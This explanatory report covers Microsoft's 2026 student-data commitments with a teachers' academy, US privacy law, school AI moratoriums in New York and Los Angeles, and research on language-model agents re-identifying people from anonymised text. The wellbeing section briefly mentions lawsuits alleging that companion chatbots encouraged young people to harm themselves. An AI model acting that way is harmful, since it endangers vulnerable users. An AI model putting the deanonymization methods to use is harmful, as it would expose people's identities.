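# Microsoft's 2026 safety and privacy commitments for AI in US schools

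## What did Microsoft promise, and when?

In September 2026, Microsoft signed the National AI Safety & Privacy Standard ("the Standard") with the teacher-training academy of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union. The agreement limits how Microsoft's educational AI products may handle data and treat students in US schools. Its ten principles include commitments not to train AI models on students' or teachers' data except for narrow safety purposes, not to sell that data, not to offer chatbot features that simulate friendship, and to report data breaches within 72 hours. A school district that licenses the products can add these protections to its Microsoft contract and then enforce them like any other term.

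### Timeline

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, signed the agreement electronically on Labor Day, 7 September 2026. The 31-page document is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). Its two-year term began when they signed, and both sides must agree in writing to renew it. Two of Microsoft's duties are due within 90 days of signing, by 6 December: making the protections available to districts that ask for them, and producing plain-language material about its products for families and teachers.

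Microsoft (2026) and the AFT announced the agreement in a joint press release on 9 September. Smith and Weingarten held a news conference in New York with Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City affiliate. About a week earlier, the country's two largest school systems, New York City and Los Angeles, had announced one-year restrictions on students' use of AI.

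Starting 1 November, districts could add the protections to their agreements. According to Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, any US district can add them to a new or existing agreement without renegotiating or renewing it.

Press accounts and the signed text seem to differ on whether a district has to act to get the protections. Fortune's *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported Smith as saying that they would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district took any action. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) carried a similar remark. Under the signed text, however, the ten principles apply to products that Microsoft provides to a customer "who has opted in", and a district can enforce them once its own agreement includes them. Both accounts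 could be true if Microsoft follows the same practices for all its school customers but only some of them can enforce those practices. A district that wants to be able to enforce them is safer assuming that it has to ask for that right.

On 9 November the AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement of the same kind with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

On 2 December, four days before the 90-day deadline, Microsoft published "Understanding AI for Schools", a plain-language guide that THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) describes as building on the September agreement. The same day, the education news site EdSurge ran Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, a report on the commitments and their critics. In it, Justin Spelhaug, president of Microsoft Elevate, which oversees the company's work with schools,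 said about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the protections. On 3 December, *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too* (Weingarten and Smith, 2026) argued for privacy rules in Time magazine.

The December coverage concerned a promise that Microsoft had made in September and that districts had been able to take up for a month. EdSurge's present-tense headline could easily make the promise seem new, but the article gives the September date.

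### The parties

The agreement is between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction ("the Academy"). Microsoft's commitments cover generative AI services ("educational products" in this report) that the company designs and markets mainly for education and that students and staff use under a school's agreement.

The AFT is a union with 1.8 million members, including teachers, school support staff, university staff, government employees and health workers. The UFT has about 200,000 members in New York City. Mulgrew helped announce the Standard and the UFT's name is on the press release, but the UFT did not sign the agreement and is not a party to it.

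The AFT and the UFT founded the Academy in July 2025, in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies put up $23 million, according to *United States* (2025), an article by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. The Academy offers AFT members free training in using AI and occupies space in the UFT's headquarters. It aims to reach 400,000 educators over five years, roughly a tenth of the US teaching workforce.

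Weingarten signed on the Academy's behalf, although her printed title is AFT president. Microsoft helps fund the Academy, which negotiated the agreement with the company and has the right to enforce it. The AFT calls the agreement "hard-fought", and the funding does not prove that the Academy was lenient with Microsoft. But it does give districts a reason to value their own contractual rights, which do not depend on the Academy's willingness to act.

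The Academy wrote the text for more than one company. It describes an agreement between the Academy and "any AI Provider" that the Academy engages, and the signed copy has blank lines for further signatories. In September, Microsoft was the only company that had signed. At the briefing on the agreement, Weingarten said talks with Anthropic and OpenAI were still under way (Education Week, 2026).

### Training a model on data

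The first of the ten principles is a ban on training, so it helps to know what the word covers.

A generative AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together determine its output for a given input. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this an enormous number of times. The examples shape the weights but are not stored as files in the finished model, though models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Removing one person's contribution after training is hard, and deleting the original file does not remove it from the model.

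Using a model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. When a student pastes a draft essay into a chatbot and asks for comments, the model computes a reply from the essay and its existing weights. The company may still keep a copy of the essay and the reply on its servers. It decides separately whether to delete that copy, store it for the school, or use it in the next round of training. A promise not to train on student data therefore does not by itself limit how long the company stores the data. Other principles in the Standard deal with storage.

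The National Academy for AI Instruction's text defines training more broadly than the ordinary technical definition does. It covers any use of data to develop, fine-tune, update or improve a model, or to alter its "weights, parameters, or behaviors". Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular task. The word "behaviors" matters because a company can change how a chatbot responds without changing its weights, for instance by rewriting the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation. On a plain reading, a company that studied students' chats to rewrite those instructions would be training under the Standard's definition.

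### FERPA and COPPA

Two US federal laws govern much of what happens to student data. Both predate generative AI, and they impose duties on different people.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, which in practice means nearly all public schools. Parents may inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct them, and the school generally needs their written consent before it discloses identifiable information from those records. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

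The consent rule has exceptions, and the most important one for software lets a school treat an outside company as a "school official". To qualify, the company must do work that the school would otherwise assign to its own staff, and the school must keep direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them. Districts commonly rely on this exception when they buy classroom software, which is why families do not sign a form for each program.

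FERPA regulates schools directly and vendors only indirectly. The Department of Education can withhold funds from a school that violates the law and can cut off a vendor that misuses records, but families cannot sue under it. FERPA does not cover properly de-identified data, and it has no rules specific to AI training.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to companies whose commercial online services target children under 13 or knowingly collect their data. These companies must tell parents what they collect and get their verifiable consent first. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, has long accepted that a school may consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes and not for its own commercial purposes.

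As Gioino notes, the statute does not address how companies train AI models. The Commission partly addressed this in 2025, when it amended its COPPA rule and explained that companies need separate parental consent to give a child's information to a third party for AI training. COPPA still protects only children under 13.

COPPA does not apply to a 15-year-old who uses a chatbot under her district's licence. FERPA binds her district, and limits the vendor through the district's control of the records, but it gives her parents no claim against the vendor if it trains a model on her essays. Her protection against that comes mainly from the district's contract and any student-privacy law her state has passed. In their joint press release, the AFT and Microsoft justified the agreement by "the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules" on AI in schools. That is a fair description of federal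 rules about AI in particular, but other laws do protect student data.

### Processors and controllers

The Standard also uses two terms from data-protection law. The controller decides why and how to use personal data. The processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a school hires a firm to print and post its report cards, the school is the controller and the firm is the processor. If the firm then used the addresses to sell school photographs, it would be acting as a controller, because it would be making its own decisions about the data.

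In an addendum on its services to the Academy, Microsoft describes itself as a processor that handles personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. These instructions include the contract terms, the settings that the customer's administrators choose, and the customer's use of the service. For example, when a teacher saves a document to Microsoft's online storage, that counts as an instruction to receive the file, store it and make it available. The student data Microsoft holds therefore depends a good deal on which services the school has licensed and how its staff have set them up.

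The label also determines who must do certain jobs, most clearly obtaining parental consent. Under the Standard, a company that acts as controller must obtain any consent that COPPA requires for children under 13. If the company is a processor, the district must obtain that consent or choose which products to disable, and the company supplies a way to record which children have consent. Microsoft confirms this division in the agreement's list of certifications and legal assurances, where it calls itself a "school-authorized service provider" and assigns any required notice and consent to the school.

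A controller has to run a process through which families can ask what data it holds about their child, while a processor only has to give the district reasonable help in answering them. For most families whose children use Microsoft's products at school, the district is therefore the place to ask.

### The ten principles

Once a district has opted in, Microsoft must comply with all ten principles in every educational product it provides to that district, and meeting only some of them does not count as compliance. The table summarizes each principle in one line, based on Microsoft's fact sheet and the signed text.

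| No. | Principle | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No training on student or educator data | Microsoft may not use this data to train or improve AI models, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security. |
| 2 | Data minimization by design | Products may collect only the data that they need to deliver the service. |
| 3 | Customer data ownership | The data belongs to the district and its students, and Microsoft may not sell it or use it for advertising. |
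| 4 | Human oversight and explainability | People must be able to review what the AI decides, and Microsoft may not offer AI companions. |
| 5 | Real accountability | Microsoft must hold or pursue independent certifications, report breaches within 72 hours and fix violations. |
| 6 | Security that matches the stakes | Microsoft must protect the data, restrict access to it and have outside experts test its defences every year. |
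| 7 | Meaningful consent and transparency for families | Microsoft must explain in plain language how its products work. |
| 8 | Equity, accessibility and inclusion | Products must work fairly for all students, and Microsoft must fund an independent study of whether they do. |
| 9 | No feature creep and no vendor lock-in | Districts get notice of significant new features, control whether to use them, and can take their data to another supplier. |
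| 10 | Long-term data responsibility | The bans on training and sale continue permanently after a contract ends. |

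## Why were parents and districts pushing AI out of classrooms?

New York City and Los Angeles announced restrictions on students' use of AI five days before Microsoft signed the Standard. The negotiators had presumably written most of the text by then, so the restrictions probably did not prompt it. But parents had been campaigning for most of a year, and ABC News described Microsoft's agreement as a response to a growing backlash against AI and screen time.

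### New York City's moratorium

On 2 September 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. It applies to all software in which students themselves use generative AI. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the school system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026).

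Under the New York school system's policy, set out in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the moratorium ends at grade 8, and older students get "limited, guided" use of AI for approved purposes. Press summaries that treat New York and Los Angeles together can give the impression that New York's moratorium also covers high schools.

High school students' use of AI is still heavily restricted. All of them must take two 45-minute lessons on AI, covering how it works, data privacy and bias. Students in career-readiness courses may use the AI tools those courses require, with a teacher supervising. Schools can also apply to join five pilots, but the city has capped these at 50,000 students in total and five classes per school. If the 600,000 younger students are two-thirds of enrolment, about 300,000 are in high school, and the pilots can reach at most one in six of them. Pilot students use Quill,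 a reading and writing tool, for only 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a mathematics tool they may not use for homework, for 20. None of the five pilot tools is a Microsoft product.

The policy exempts assistive technology provided under a student's disability plan, and students with disabilities and English learners keep other tools they need. It bans companion chatbots in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but staff may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a student moves up or graduates. So this school year, the Standard's protections probably matter more to New York's teachers, whose data it also covers, than to its students.

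Samuels justified the moratorium mainly by arguing that generative AI can get in the way of the human contact and hands-on learning that young children need. A separate review, which every tool must pass before a school can use it, already covered data privacy. The school system says this review does not yet cover bias or whether a tool helps students learn. A product could therefore pass New York's privacy review and still be barred from a fifth-grade classroom. A new advisory coalition of students, parents, educators and others is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

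### The Los Angeles restrictions

Los Angeles restricted more grades, and did so less formally. On the same day, staff of the Los Angeles Unified School District told a school board committee that students could no longer use generative AI on district devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reported that senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. Board members at the meeting had not known about the decision. One of them, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the policy but was uneasy that it had not come from the board.

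The restriction covers all grades. Before it took effect, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools once they had completed a digital citizenship lesson and reviewed the district's rules. Officials told the committee that the new policy would last until further notice. However, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that it applied to the 2026–27 school year, during a review of how students should use AI and what safeguards are needed. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, said she did not expect the pause to be permanent.

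Los Angeles enforces the policy with a web filter that blocks any site or app it categorizes as an AI tool, on devices that serve an estimated 378,000 students, Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*. The filter also works on a student's own laptop while the student is signed in to a district account. Otherwise, students can still use a chatbot for homework at home. Teachers may still use AI on district devices.

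Officials did not describe exceptions like New York's when they announced the block. The district's separate screen-time rules do make an exception for students with disabilities, who may use devices without limit when they need to, according to The LA Local. Yu (2026) reported in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* that the district said in November it would survey parents, students and staff about AI. The committee is to send its recommendations to the board by the end of the school year.

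Both school systems also plan to audit their education technology contracts for privacy, transparency and accountability. Stronger contract terms could help Microsoft in those audits, but would not by themselves return its products to classrooms.

### The parents' campaign in New York

Keierleber reports that Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, became alarmed when her fourth-grade son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. Clancy later wrote that she founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces because she could not find the information parents needed. In 2025 her group and others, including campaigners on student privacy, climate and racial justice, formed a coalition to demand a moratorium.

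The coalition posted its petition in December 2025, after a public forum recorded by the blog NYC Public School Parents (2025). In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson asked the city to sign no new contracts for AI products and to pause products that students already used or that mined their data. The initial signers included two UFT chapter leaders.

At first the city encouraged teachers to use AI, releasing guidance in March 2026 that supported its use for research and drafting but not for grading or discipline. The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026) called this part of what was shaping up to be "a larger embrace" of the technology, possibly including a high school devoted to AI. On 16 April, campaigners rallied at City Hall and delivered their petition, which had nearly 2,000 signatures according to Class Size Matters' *Parents,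 Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026).

The campaign then won several local fights. Clancy's own account, *A Week Inside*, describes how Samuels cancelled the plan for an AI high school, which would have closed an existing middle school, on 27 April. Two days later, people testified against AI for seven hours at a meeting of the city's education panel and defeated a contract for AI-powered learning platforms for young children.

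In June, 29 City Council members, more than half, asked for a two-year moratorium. They objected that the city's draft guidance did nothing to strengthen privacy protection where AI companies were involved, K-12 Dive reported. A school system spokesperson told News 12 that the previous administration had pushed AI without properly involving families, and promised a new policy soon.

The September moratorium was half as long as the campaigners had asked for, and it allowed the high school pilots and teachers' own use of AI to continue.

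### The national call for a five-year pause

On the day in April that campaigners took their petition to City Hall, Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, published a national statement. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) proposed keeping all student-facing generative AI out of schools, from pre-kindergarten to grade 12, for five years. Its backers were 120 organizations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). Clancy was one of the statement's five authors, so the New York and national campaigns were not independent of each other.

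The statement puts the burden of proof on the companies. Schools would use the five years to check whether products are safe and improve learning without doing students' thinking for them. Products that failed would stay out of classrooms. Emily Cherkin, a teacher and co-author, compared the current situation to a children's hospital prescribing an untested drug because it had "the potential" to save lives.

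The analogy is partly fair, since schools often buy software long before anyone has measured its effects. But the signatories also want proof of "absolute safety", covering everything from addiction to cyberbullying. Hardly any product could meet that standard, and a school system that applied it literally might never end the pause.

### Data, well-being and learning

The campaigners' arguments fall under several heads, and Microsoft's commitments answer some of them much better than others.

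Fairplay's signatories warned that companies can use students' conversations to build intimate profiles of them, keep them online for longer and train models. They concluded that, for now, the only sure protection is not to use chatbots. Haimson argued that most AI programs violate New York's student-privacy law by using personal information for commercial purposes and product improvement. She cited Amira, a reading program that collects recordings of children's voices. The Standard's limits on training and selling data address this complaint, but only for Microsoft's products, and Amira belongs to another company.

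The worry about well-being is that children form attachments to chatbots that pose as friends or mentors. Fairplay's statement cites lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged young people to harm themselves, including cases against Character.AI, a companion service that had received favourable coverage as a classroom tool in 2023. The allegations are grave, but they mostly concern services for the general public and are weaker evidence about products that schools license and supervise. In an August letter on screen time, the US Department of Education similarly asked schools not to conflate education technology with consumer technology, though it left decisions about devices to local officials. Microsoft's promise not to offer companion features is meant to address the worry about attachment.

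Concerns about learning are harder to address in a contract. Campaigners say that students who let a machine do their reading, writing and reasoning do not develop those skills, and that students who study with chatbots overestimate how much they have learned. They also fear that AI will weaken the relationship between teacher and student. A ban on training does not stop a student from having a chatbot write her essay. Clancy later faulted the Standard for neglecting both learning and well-being.

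Some objections have little to do with product design. In the petition, Haimson cites the electricity and water that data centres consume, and argues that the city could spend the money on smaller classes. Avilés and Clancy (2026), a council member and the parent organizer, complained that the education department was giving tens of millions of public dollars to technology companies while ignoring the community.

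### Other districts and the states

In early December, New York and Los Angeles were still the campaign's best-known victories, and it is unclear how many smaller districts have followed them. But Schools Beyond Screens, the parents' group that pressed for the Los Angeles restrictions, has expanded from there to other parts of the country, according to OPB's *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* (2026). Clancy's group has a chapter in Vancouver, Canada.

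State legislatures have considered many bills on AI in education but have shown less interest in bans. Legislators in 31 states had introduced 134 bills on the subject in 2026 by late May, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *AI in K-12 Education* (2026). The Learning Agency reviewed that year's bills and found only a couple that dealt specifically with AI in schools. Those would have banned AI or chatbots from classrooms, which the reviewer considered an overreach because the bans would also cover products with proper safeguards and evidence of better results.

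Pluribus News counted more than a dozen new state laws in 2026 intended to prepare students for AI and protect them from its downsides. FutureEd's examples regulate AI or require schools to teach it, but don't remove it from classrooms. Alabama now requires students to take a computer science course that includes AI to graduate. Idaho ordered a state framework covering areas such as privacy and purchasing, and its districts must adopt matching policies. Maryland required its education department to issue guidance and keep it up to date. Several states have separately limited screen time in schools, which may reduce students' use of AI even where the limits don't mention it.

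### What teachers and parents told pollsters

Teachers are more worried about AI than hopeful, but many have used it. For its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), Ipsos questioned a representative sample of 545 US schoolteachers between 27 April and 5 May, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Forty percent thought AI's effect on school education was negative, 9% positive and 49% mixed. But 62% had used AI in their own work, and 69% of those teachers said it made them more productive.

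Press reports often cite two of the poll's other results, which came from differently worded questions. In one, 78% of teachers agreed that schools should teach responsible use of AI, and 44% of all teachers agreed strongly. In the other, Ipsos asked teachers how well a statement described their own view, and 54% said "extremely" or "very" well for the statement that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking skills. Another 18% said "somewhat well", so the usual figure of 54% leaves out some teachers who partly share the concern. Only 3% said "extremely" or "very" well for the statement that AI helps students who are behind to catch up.

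Much of this concern must come from what students do outside lessons, because 56% of teachers said their students did not use AI in the classroom at all in an average week. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026) found that 47% of high school teachers called AI's effect negative, compared with 32% of elementary teachers. New York City, by contrast, put its tightest limits on the younger grades. The two are compatible if older students use AI more, and the city's case for protecting young children rests on their development rather than on how much they cheat.

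Most schools had neither banned AI nor written rules for it. Only a third of the teachers polled said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 52% said their school had given no guidance or that they were unsure what the guidance was. The poll included no question about a moratorium or data privacy, so neither the campaigners nor Microsoft can claim its results as an endorsement.

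Surveys also suggest that parents are cautious about AI in schools. In a February 2026 poll of 1,511 public-school parents, commissioned by the National Parents Union, an advocacy group, 8 in 10 wanted more guardrails on AI for their children (Vilcarino, 2026, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*). "Guardrails" could mean anything from a contract like Microsoft's to a ban, and the headline figure does not show which of them parents had in mind. In a separate survey of mothers in autumn 2025, about a third were open to AI in schools if there were proper oversight and safety standards (Klein, 2026, *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools*).

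## What may Microsoft do with students' and teachers' data?

Once a district has opted in, Microsoft may use students' and teachers' data to run the products the district has licensed, to keep users and systems safe, and to comply with the law. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, and it may train AI models on it only for safety. The commitments are weakest on technical data about how the products run, which Microsoft may use for "product improvements" as long as nobody could reasonably trace it to a person. Language models are getting better at tracing anonymous records to people.

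### Covered Data and Telemetry Data

The protection a piece of data gets depends on whether it counts as Covered Data or Telemetry Data.

The protected category, Covered Data, includes any information directly related to an identifiable student, such as her name, grades, disciplinary record, prompts and the replies she gets. It also includes device identifiers, location, patterns of behaviour and metadata, such as the time she sent a message. The National Academy for AI Instruction's text calls this definition "intentionally broad" and adds a rule to treat information as student data in doubtful cases.

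Covered Data also includes data that teachers, administrators and the district own or generate when they use an educational product. This data does not have to identify anyone, so a lesson plan on photosynthesis qualifies even if it contains nothing personal.

Telemetry Data is technical and operational data about a product, such as how often a feature crashes or how long a reply takes. Microsoft must first de-identify it, so that nobody could reasonably use it to identify or describe a particular student or teacher, or link it to one. Microsoft may link telemetry to a district only for certain purposes, including security, debugging, capacity planning and product improvement. It may not use any telemetry to train generative models, profile students, personalize a student's results, advertise or infer behaviour.

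Covered Data can become Telemetry Data. For example, a record that a student opened a quiz at 9:14 p.m. is Covered Data while it includes her account name. It can become Telemetry Data if Microsoft removes everything that could reasonably link it to her.

### The ban on training

Under Principle 1, Microsoft may not use Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve" any AI model. Because benchmarking means testing how well a model performs, Microsoft may not even use students' essays to check whether a new model gives better feedback than the old one.

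The ban also covers de-identified, aggregated and transformed versions of the data, which makes the Standard stricter than FERPA on this point. Microsoft also may not use Covered Data to generate synthetic data, such as artificial essays that imitate real ones. It may train on synthetic data that it made without any Covered Data, as long as nobody could reasonably trace the result back to a student, teacher or district.

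The ban also applies to training on data Microsoft collected before the agreement, but it does not require Microsoft to undo the effects of any earlier training. The ban continues indefinitely after the agreement ends, and it binds Microsoft's subsidiaries, subcontractors and partners. It does not cover another company's model that a user adds independently, so a district that connects such a model to a Microsoft product would need to check that company's terms.

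### The safety exception

Microsoft may use Covered Data to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy harm to users and threats to its products' security. The National Academy for AI Instruction's examples include self-harm, grooming, child sexual abuse material, bullying, threats of violence and unauthorized access. Microsoft must meet all of these conditions:

- The processing must be reasonably necessary for the safety or security purpose.
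- Microsoft may use the data only for that purpose, and not for general training, profiling, personalization, advertising or unrelated products.
- It may process only the minimum amount of data that the purpose reasonably requires.
- It may keep the data only as long as that purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify it.
- It must keep records from which an auditor could check what the processing was for, how long the data is kept and what safeguards apply.
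- It may not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is testing or improving a specific safety feature.

The exception is to be read narrowly, and Microsoft has the burden of showing that it has met every condition.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. Many safety systems use a classifier, a separate model that labels messages as dangerous or harmless. Microsoft could use students' messages to improve a classifier without changing the chatbot. But the Standard also allows safety functions that are part of a larger model. If Microsoft adjusted the chatbot to respond better to students in crisis, it would change the same weights that produce essay feedback and quizzes. Microsoft could call this an improvement to a specific safeguard, while a district could call it training a generative model on student data. The rule of narrow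 reading favours the district, but the wording is not conclusive.

The Academy can also ask Microsoft each year for a plain-language statement signed by a senior officer. The officer must confirm that Microsoft used no Covered Data for training outside the exception during the previous twelve months, and that no data, lessons or model improvements passed from safety systems into other models or products. The second point would be easy to confirm for a separate classifier, but much harder for a safety function built into the chatbot.

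This clause is headed "Annual Confirmation Required", but Microsoft has to provide the statement only on request. The Academy's checklist includes receiving and reviewing the statement every year, so the Academy evidently intends to ask. The statement goes to the Academy, so a district that wants its own copy should ask for one in its contract. The record-keeping condition also begins with "upon request". Taken literally, it doesn't require Microsoft to keep audit records until someone asks for them, so it would be sensible to ask at the start.

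### Limits on collection

Under Principle 2, Microsoft may collect only the data it strictly needs to deliver the product a district has licensed. This can include a student's class, teacher, device or approximate location if the product requires it.

Microsoft needs a district's explicit written approval before it tracks students' behaviour or precise location, logs their keystrokes or continuously monitors their attention. It needs the same approval to build long-term profiles of students or teachers, or to collect biometric data, which includes face recognition, voice prints, eye tracking and attempts to infer emotions. For location tracking, a documented safety or operational need can also be enough.

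These are strong defaults, but a district can waive them. A district worried about cheating could approve keystroke logging. The Standard does not require the district to ask parents or even tell them, although laws might.

Two Microsoft products that help students practise public speaking, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, are exempt from the entire list of prohibited practices without needing a waiver. According to the agreement, they process only what they need for coaching, feedback and progress reports, during an activity that the user starts. Some exemption makes sense, because a program can hardly coach a speaker without analysing her voice. But this one also covers location tracking and keystroke logging, which a speaking coach has no obvious need for. The bans on training and selling still apply to the recordings.

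Before activating a new feature that could materially increase the risk to students' privacy or safety, Microsoft must carry out a privacy impact assessment, a review of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Microsoft follows its own standard procedure for the assessment and shares the relevant documents on request, subject to confidentiality terms.

### Ownership, storage and memory

Under Principle 3, all Covered Data belongs "exclusively" to the district and its students. Microsoft may share it only to provide the service, comply with the law or protect minors, and may not use it for research or product development. Teachers are not among the owners, although a teachers' union helped negotiate the agreement. The Standard protects a teacher's lesson plans from Microsoft but doesn't give the teacher any claim to them against the district.

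Districts can export their data at any time in common formats such as CSV or PDF. If Microsoft cannot export some of the data, it must identify what is missing and justify leaving it out. Microsoft must keep Covered Data in North America or the European Union, so a US district's data may be held abroad, but the district must be able to find out which region holds it.

Some products keep memory files, which are facts, preferences or summaries saved from one session to the next. If a student tells a chatbot in October that she struggles with fractions, it might still take this into account in March. Users must be able to see what a product has saved about them, erase it permanently and turn the memory off without losing access to the product. Parents of younger students do this through the district. Microsoft may use a memory file only to serve the person it concerns.

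Districts can also have memory disabled for everyone. Under Principle 2, a district "must" disable any persistent memory not governed by its retention and deletion settings or equivalent controls. But under another provision, the agreement imposes no obligations on districts. Microsoft has to provide a way to turn memory off, but a district should not assume that anyone else will check whether it is off.

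### Retention and deletion

Districts decide how long to keep prompts and replies. Principle 10 allows Microsoft to keep Covered Data only as long as it needs it to deliver the service, and refers to Principle 3 for a maximum period. Principle 3 requires deletion within 180 days after a district initiates it, but sets no maximum age for data. A conversation can therefore be kept for years if the district's settings allow it.

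Once the district starts the deletion, Microsoft has 180 days to remove the data permanently from its active systems. It must also purge backups on a cycle of no more than 180 days. It is unclear from the text whether the two periods run at the same time or one after the other, so a backup copy could last for almost a year. Microsoft may keep data longer when the law requires it, when the data could be evidence in a legal dispute, or under the safety exception. A district can ask for written confirmation when deletion is complete.

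The Academy intends to have prompts and replies from its own use of the products deleted at the end of each session, unless it chooses to keep them longer for a specific educational purpose. This does not apply to districts, but they could adopt the same setting where a product offers it. Teachers and anyone investigating a complaint would then have no record of what a student had asked.

### One student's prompt

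Suppose Maya, a 15-year-old, uses Microsoft's Study and Learn Agent, a chatbot that quizzes students and explains their course material. Her district has added the protections to its agreement. One evening she uploads her biology notes, asks for a quiz on chapter 5, and mentions that she can't concentrate because her parents are splitting up.

Assuming the agent counts as an educational product, her message, her notes and the quiz are Covered Data. Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in the Study and Learn Agent* says they stay within the district's tenant (its own section of Microsoft's cloud), under the same security and compliance policies as the district's other files. Microsoft's guide for schools adds that the district's usual retention policies apply and that the agent has no separate database of student data.

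Maya's teachers cannot see the conversation unless she shares it. But the agent handles data the same way as Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot for work and school accounts, which logs prompts and responses. Microsoft notes that a customer's IT administrators can search these logs. Districts can also use a separate compliance tool to monitor harmful interactions. Microsoft calls the agent "a private experience for each student", which is true of teachers, but a teenager could easily think this means that no adult at school can read what she writes.

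Microsoft's staff may access this data only as far as their jobs require, and the company must log each access and keep the logs for at least 180 days. In older documentation for a related Copilot product, Microsoft said that its abuse monitoring worked in real time and gave the company no standing access to customers' data.

If Maya's request triggers a web search, a few words based on it go to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft says it does not link these queries to her account or her district. But it handles them under its general terms of service, as an independent controller rather than as the district's processor. It is unclear whether the Standard still protects those words, because they derive from Covered Data but general-purpose search services fall outside the agreement.

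Content filters check the agent's output, and the safety exception would also allow Microsoft to screen Maya's message for signs of danger. Her remark about her parents is sad but gives Microsoft no reason to do more than screen it. If she had written about hurting herself, Microsoft could process the message to deal with the risk and keep it for as long as reasonably needed to do so. Microsoft could also use it to improve a self-harm classifier, but not to make the agent better at writing biology quizzes.

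The telemetry should contain much less. Microsoft gives counts of feature use as an example and says it does not collect the content of conversations or study materials through telemetry. A record might show that somebody in the district generated a quiz at 9:14 p.m. and that the reply took three seconds, but it should contain nothing about Maya's parents.

If the district deletes that year's conversations on 30 June 2027, Microsoft has until 27 December to remove Maya's from its active systems. If the backup period starts only then, a copy could remain until late June 2028. Microsoft could keep the telemetry record even longer, because the duty to delete applies only to Covered Data.

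### Tracing anonymous data to a person

Removing names from data does not always make it anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details can be unique to one person. By a well-known estimate, ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. To name the person, someone also needs a second source that contains both the name and some of the same details. Matching the two sources used to take skilled work, which protected most people in practice, but language models can now do much of that work cheaply.

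In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarize each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. In a harder test using partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the researchers judged that the agent identified 9.

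Removing names gives only limited protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 fictional interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview was based on. The best models, with web search, identified 47–48% of the people. The researchers then used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for removing personal details, to mask the names in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. The average success rate on these interviews fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. People were mostly identifiable from ordinary phrasing, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. Replacing such details with false ones reduced the average to 34% but also made the interviews inaccurate.

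These results come from adults with a public presence online, and most 15-year-olds have much less of one. Sparks (2026) notes in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that no such research has used student data. Studies of student text have mostly dealt with removing identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that language models find more identifiers than earlier methods but often remove too much. It found only two public educational datasets with labelled personal information.

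The second source could also be other school material rather than the public web. Both the school and the company that stores this material have plenty of it. Sparks imagines a student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, which shows signs of dyslexia. A teacher's notes describe a reading programme for students with dyslexia. Another teacher asks an AI tool to help write a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine. Combining the three could reveal who the student is, her disability and her family's troubles.

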